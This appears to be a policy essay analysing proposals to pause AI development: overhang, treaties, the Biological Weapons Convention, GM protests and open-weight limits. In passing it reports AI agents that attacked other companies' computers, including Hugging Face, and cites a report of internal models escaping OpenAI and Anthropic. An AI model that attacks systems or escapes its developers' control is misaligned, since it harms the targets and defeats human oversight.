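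Catching up is easier than going further, though. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argues that Chinese companies stay within months of the frontier partly by training on the answers of American models, and that they cannot overtake American companies without American chips. If he is right, Chinese companies would catch up quickly during a pause in the United States, then slow down because they would have no newer American models to learn from. Amodei has a commercial interest in restricting his Chinese competitors, so campaigners should get an independent estimate before relying on his argument.

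### Can a planned exit prevent an overhang?

A government could end a pause by raising the limit on training a little at a time and testing the new models before each increase. Belrose replies that even a gradual exit would make progress faster than it would have been without the pause, and that politicians are unlikely to follow a careful timetable. The first objection depends on the timetable, since a slow enough one could hold progress to any rate. The second is more serious, especially if a rival is catching up. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* takes the overhang seriously and supports pausing improvements in computing hardware as well.

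Pausing research is harder than pausing hardware. If training methods keep improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train today would take 10<sup>24</sup> in a little over four years, which would put it below their proposed limit. They would therefore restrict research too, although they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea". They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, and they would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

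This part of Belrose's argument is stronger in 2026 because AI systems now do some of the research on AI. Willison notes that Anthropic produces 80 percent of its code with its own system and that OpenAI used a model to cut the cost of serving its users by 20 percent. A company that stopped training could set its existing models to work on better algorithms and have the results ready when the pause ended. A pause that limits only training would therefore leave much more room for progress than it would have in 2023. Scher and colleagues accept that once models can automate AI research, governments must also control how companies use them, which would be more intrusive.

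The same development also weakens Belrose's assumption that AI would improve gradually unless a pause interfered. The letter *Pacing the Frontier* warns that automated research could suddenly accelerate progress even without a pause. According to Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, the letter notes that some companies may be close to fully automating their research. If sudden progress is the main danger, as Belrose thinks, and automation is about to cause it, her reasoning gives governments grounds to slow automated research.

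### Safety research during a pause

A pause beginning now would leave safety researchers with much better material than GPT-4. They could study models like the OpenAI agents that attacked another company's computers in July. Belrose's comparison with the years before 2020 no longer fits, because researchers in those years had no capable models to study.

Her argument still applies to the end of the pause. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting restrictions once the field has a multi-year record of solving alignment problems. But a method that works on every model of 2026 may fail on a stronger one, and nobody could check without training the stronger model. Governments would have to either end the pause on incomplete evidence or continue it indefinitely. They could reduce this problem by letting a single monitored project train slightly stronger models and publish its safety findings. Scher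 and colleagues list such a project among the possible conditions for ending the pause, but it might be more useful while the pause is in effect.

They reply that the present course risks worse tyranny, because one company could build a superintelligence controlled by between one and ten people. That answers Belrose only if the halt stays limited. Inspecting a few hundred data centres is much like inspecting nuclear plants, but better algorithms could eventually make it necessary to inspect home computers, which would be close to the police state she fears.

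### A ban without verification

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing.

Scientists had done much to bring about the ban. In 1967 about 5,000 of them signed a petition asking President Lyndon Johnson to review American policy on chemical and biological weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who helped organise the petition, argued that germ weapons were of little use to a country with nuclear weapons and might be cheap for its enemies to copy. He later made this case to Henry Kissinger, a former Harvard colleague who had become President Nixon's national security adviser. Nixon gave up America's germ weapons in November 1969, before there was a treaty.

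The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. Within about two years of signing the convention, it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that used new genetic methods to develop weapons. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992, twenty years after the signing.

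Whether the treaty contributed to this expansion is disputed. One explanation is that Soviet leaders saw a chance to gain a secret advantage once the Americans had stopped. Another is that they thought the Americans were cheating too. The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff has written that American intelligence used double agents to feed Moscow false reports that the American programme was continuing in secret. A third explanation is that the treaty mattered little, because the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov had persuaded the leadership that Soviet biology was falling behind and that weapons work would pay for it to catch up.

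Ovchinnikov's lobbying probably explains the timing best, because genetic engineering became possible in the same years. If so, the treaty failed in the Soviet Union but didn't backfire. It did better elsewhere: AI Impacts counts the taboo on biological weapons among the strongest for any weapon, and no country openly has a biological weapons programme.

Campaigners for an AI treaty can draw two lessons from this. Countries may expand a forbidden programme because they suspect others of doing the same, so inspections should reassure honest members as well as catch cheats. Inspections are also hard to add once a treaty is in place. Negotiators spent the 1990s on an inspection system for the convention, and the United States rejected the result in 2001. Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency measures and building up to the full halt, which is the safer order.

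Training a large AI model is also easier to detect than growing bacteria, because it requires thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make, whereas a vaccine factory and a weapons plant can use the same tanks. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes using this reliance on chips to build a "Compute Pause Button" that would cut off computing power for dangerous training. The advantage will shrink if algorithms keep improving.

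### Do the GM protests offer a model?

Some people who want a pause look to Europe's campaign against GM crops for encouragement. Small groups of protesters took on rich companies selling a promising technology that had caused no obvious disaster, and won a halt in approvals that lasted over five years.

The comparison suggests that protesters don't need huge crowds. A few well-timed stunts brought the GM campaign wide publicity. It also benefited from events unrelated to GM food, including mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep. AI protesters have had more relevant events to point to in 2026, and they have gained political allies they lacked three years earlier, including Sanders and some of the companies' staff.

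But the campaign against GM food had advantages that AI protesters don't. Shoppers gained little from GM food, so supermarkets could remove it from their own brands at little cost. AI companies can't remove AI from their products, and many of their customers would miss it. European governments could also block approvals together, or ban a crop at home, without persuading the rest of the world. American states can't block AI development this way, and Congress may override the state laws that exist. AI protesters also face more industry spending. Monsanto's best-known European advertising campaign, in 1998, cost about $5 million, less than Leading the Future spent against a single congressional candidate in 2026.

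The GM and AI campaigns differ most in what a regional victory achieves. A French farmer who doesn't want GM maize in the neighbouring field gets what he wants if France bans it, even if farmers in Iowa grow nothing else. Someone who fears a superintelligent AI gains little from a French ban if a company in California or Beijing builds one. The GM protests are evidence that a movement can win a halt in one region, but Belrose's first objection applies most strongly to that kind of pause. To get a treaty, AI protesters would also need a movement, or at least some official support, in China, and they could learn little about that from the GM campaign.

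A pause on AI development defined by the number of calculations used in training could become as outdated as the EU's definition of GM crops, which ended up covering gene-edited plants.

### Limits on open-weight models

A company that runs its own model can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can remove the safeguards, and the company can't recall the copies. The main fear is that criminals or terrorists will use such models to attack computer systems or make biological weapons. The Center for AI Safety argues that attackers generally have the advantage. If someone released a deadly pathogen, AI could help develop a vaccine, but many people would die before it was ready.

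The argument became urgent in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models. A White House official accused Moonshot of training it on an Anthropic model's answers, and the Treasury Secretary said the government could sanction Chinese developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

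On 24 July technology companies published an open letter against restrictions. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argues that defenders need strong models too. It also argues that if a few companies control all the best models, each becomes a single point of failure and their customers have no alternative. Chow's *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models* (2026) reports that the signatories also warned that restrictions could drive more users to Chinese AI systems.

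The companies' positions mostly followed their interests. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and many of the other signatories build products on open weights. Closed-model companies stand to gain from limits on open weights. David Sacks warned that such rules could amount to regulatory capture, in which large companies use regulation to keep out competitors (Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026)). Yet OpenAI and Google signed the letter within days, against their apparent interest. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that this left Anthropic as the only frontier developer to decline.

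Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open weights. He wrote that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition but would not prevent attacks, because the attackers "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale copying of American models, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He doubted the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, especially in biology, and wanted tests to settle the question.

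He is right about attackers, and this also limits what a ban on American releases could achieve. Attackers will use the strongest suitable model they can download. Suppose the best Chinese open-weight model can carry out 70 of 100 test attacks (these figures are invented). Blocking the release of a new American model that can carry out 60 would take nothing away from attackers, but blocking one that can carry out 90 would keep 20 kinds of attack out of their reach, at least until another developer catches up.

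The letter is right that closed models can fail too. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models OpenAI had not released. That is a reason to control closed models as well, but it doesn't make a published model any easier to withdraw. Compulsory testing of both kinds is the better proposal, although a Chinese developer could still publish a model that had failed the American tests or never taken them. Amodei says that testing would have to be global, and he thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons, which threaten it too.

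### How each proposal could backfire

No one has tried these proposals, so the entries below are forecasts and not findings.

| Proposal | Likeliest mechanism | Early sign | Design change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt by one country | Displacement to less cautious developers | Foreign models pass the best domestic ones in independent tests | A short halt that continues only if other countries join |
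| Treaty | Displacement into secret programmes | Chips go missing from inventories and leading researchers stop publishing | Inspections that start before the limits do |
| Conditional pause | Formal compliance, with nobody ever declaring the condition met | Companies or governments rewrite the condition as models approach it | Tests chosen in advance, and a pause that starts automatically unless an outside body stops it |
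| Limits on releasing open weights | Substitution of foreign models | American start-ups switch to models that the rule doesn't reach | Limits only on models that fail safety tests and exceed what people can already download |
| Ban on using foreign open-weight models | Incumbent advantage | Closed models become more expensive while attacks continue | Safety tests for capable models from every country, in place of the ban |

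Anthropic's history shows how a conditional pause can fail. The company had promised never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Fortune reported that it dropped this promise in February 2026, four months before it proposed a collective pause. This doesn't prove that the later proposal was insincere, since being the only company bound by such a promise is a competitive disadvantage. But a condition offers little protection when it is most needed if the developer can rewrite it.

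If a pause is automatic, a faulty test could stop useful work across a whole industry. The outside body should therefore be able to lift the pause within weeks, and should have to publish its reasons.

A short halt with a known end date would also lead companies to buy chips and prepare training runs for the day it ended, producing the overhang that Belrose describes. The law could prevent this by raising the limit on training in small steps instead of lifting it on a single date. Each step would depend on safety tests of the models trained under the previous limit.
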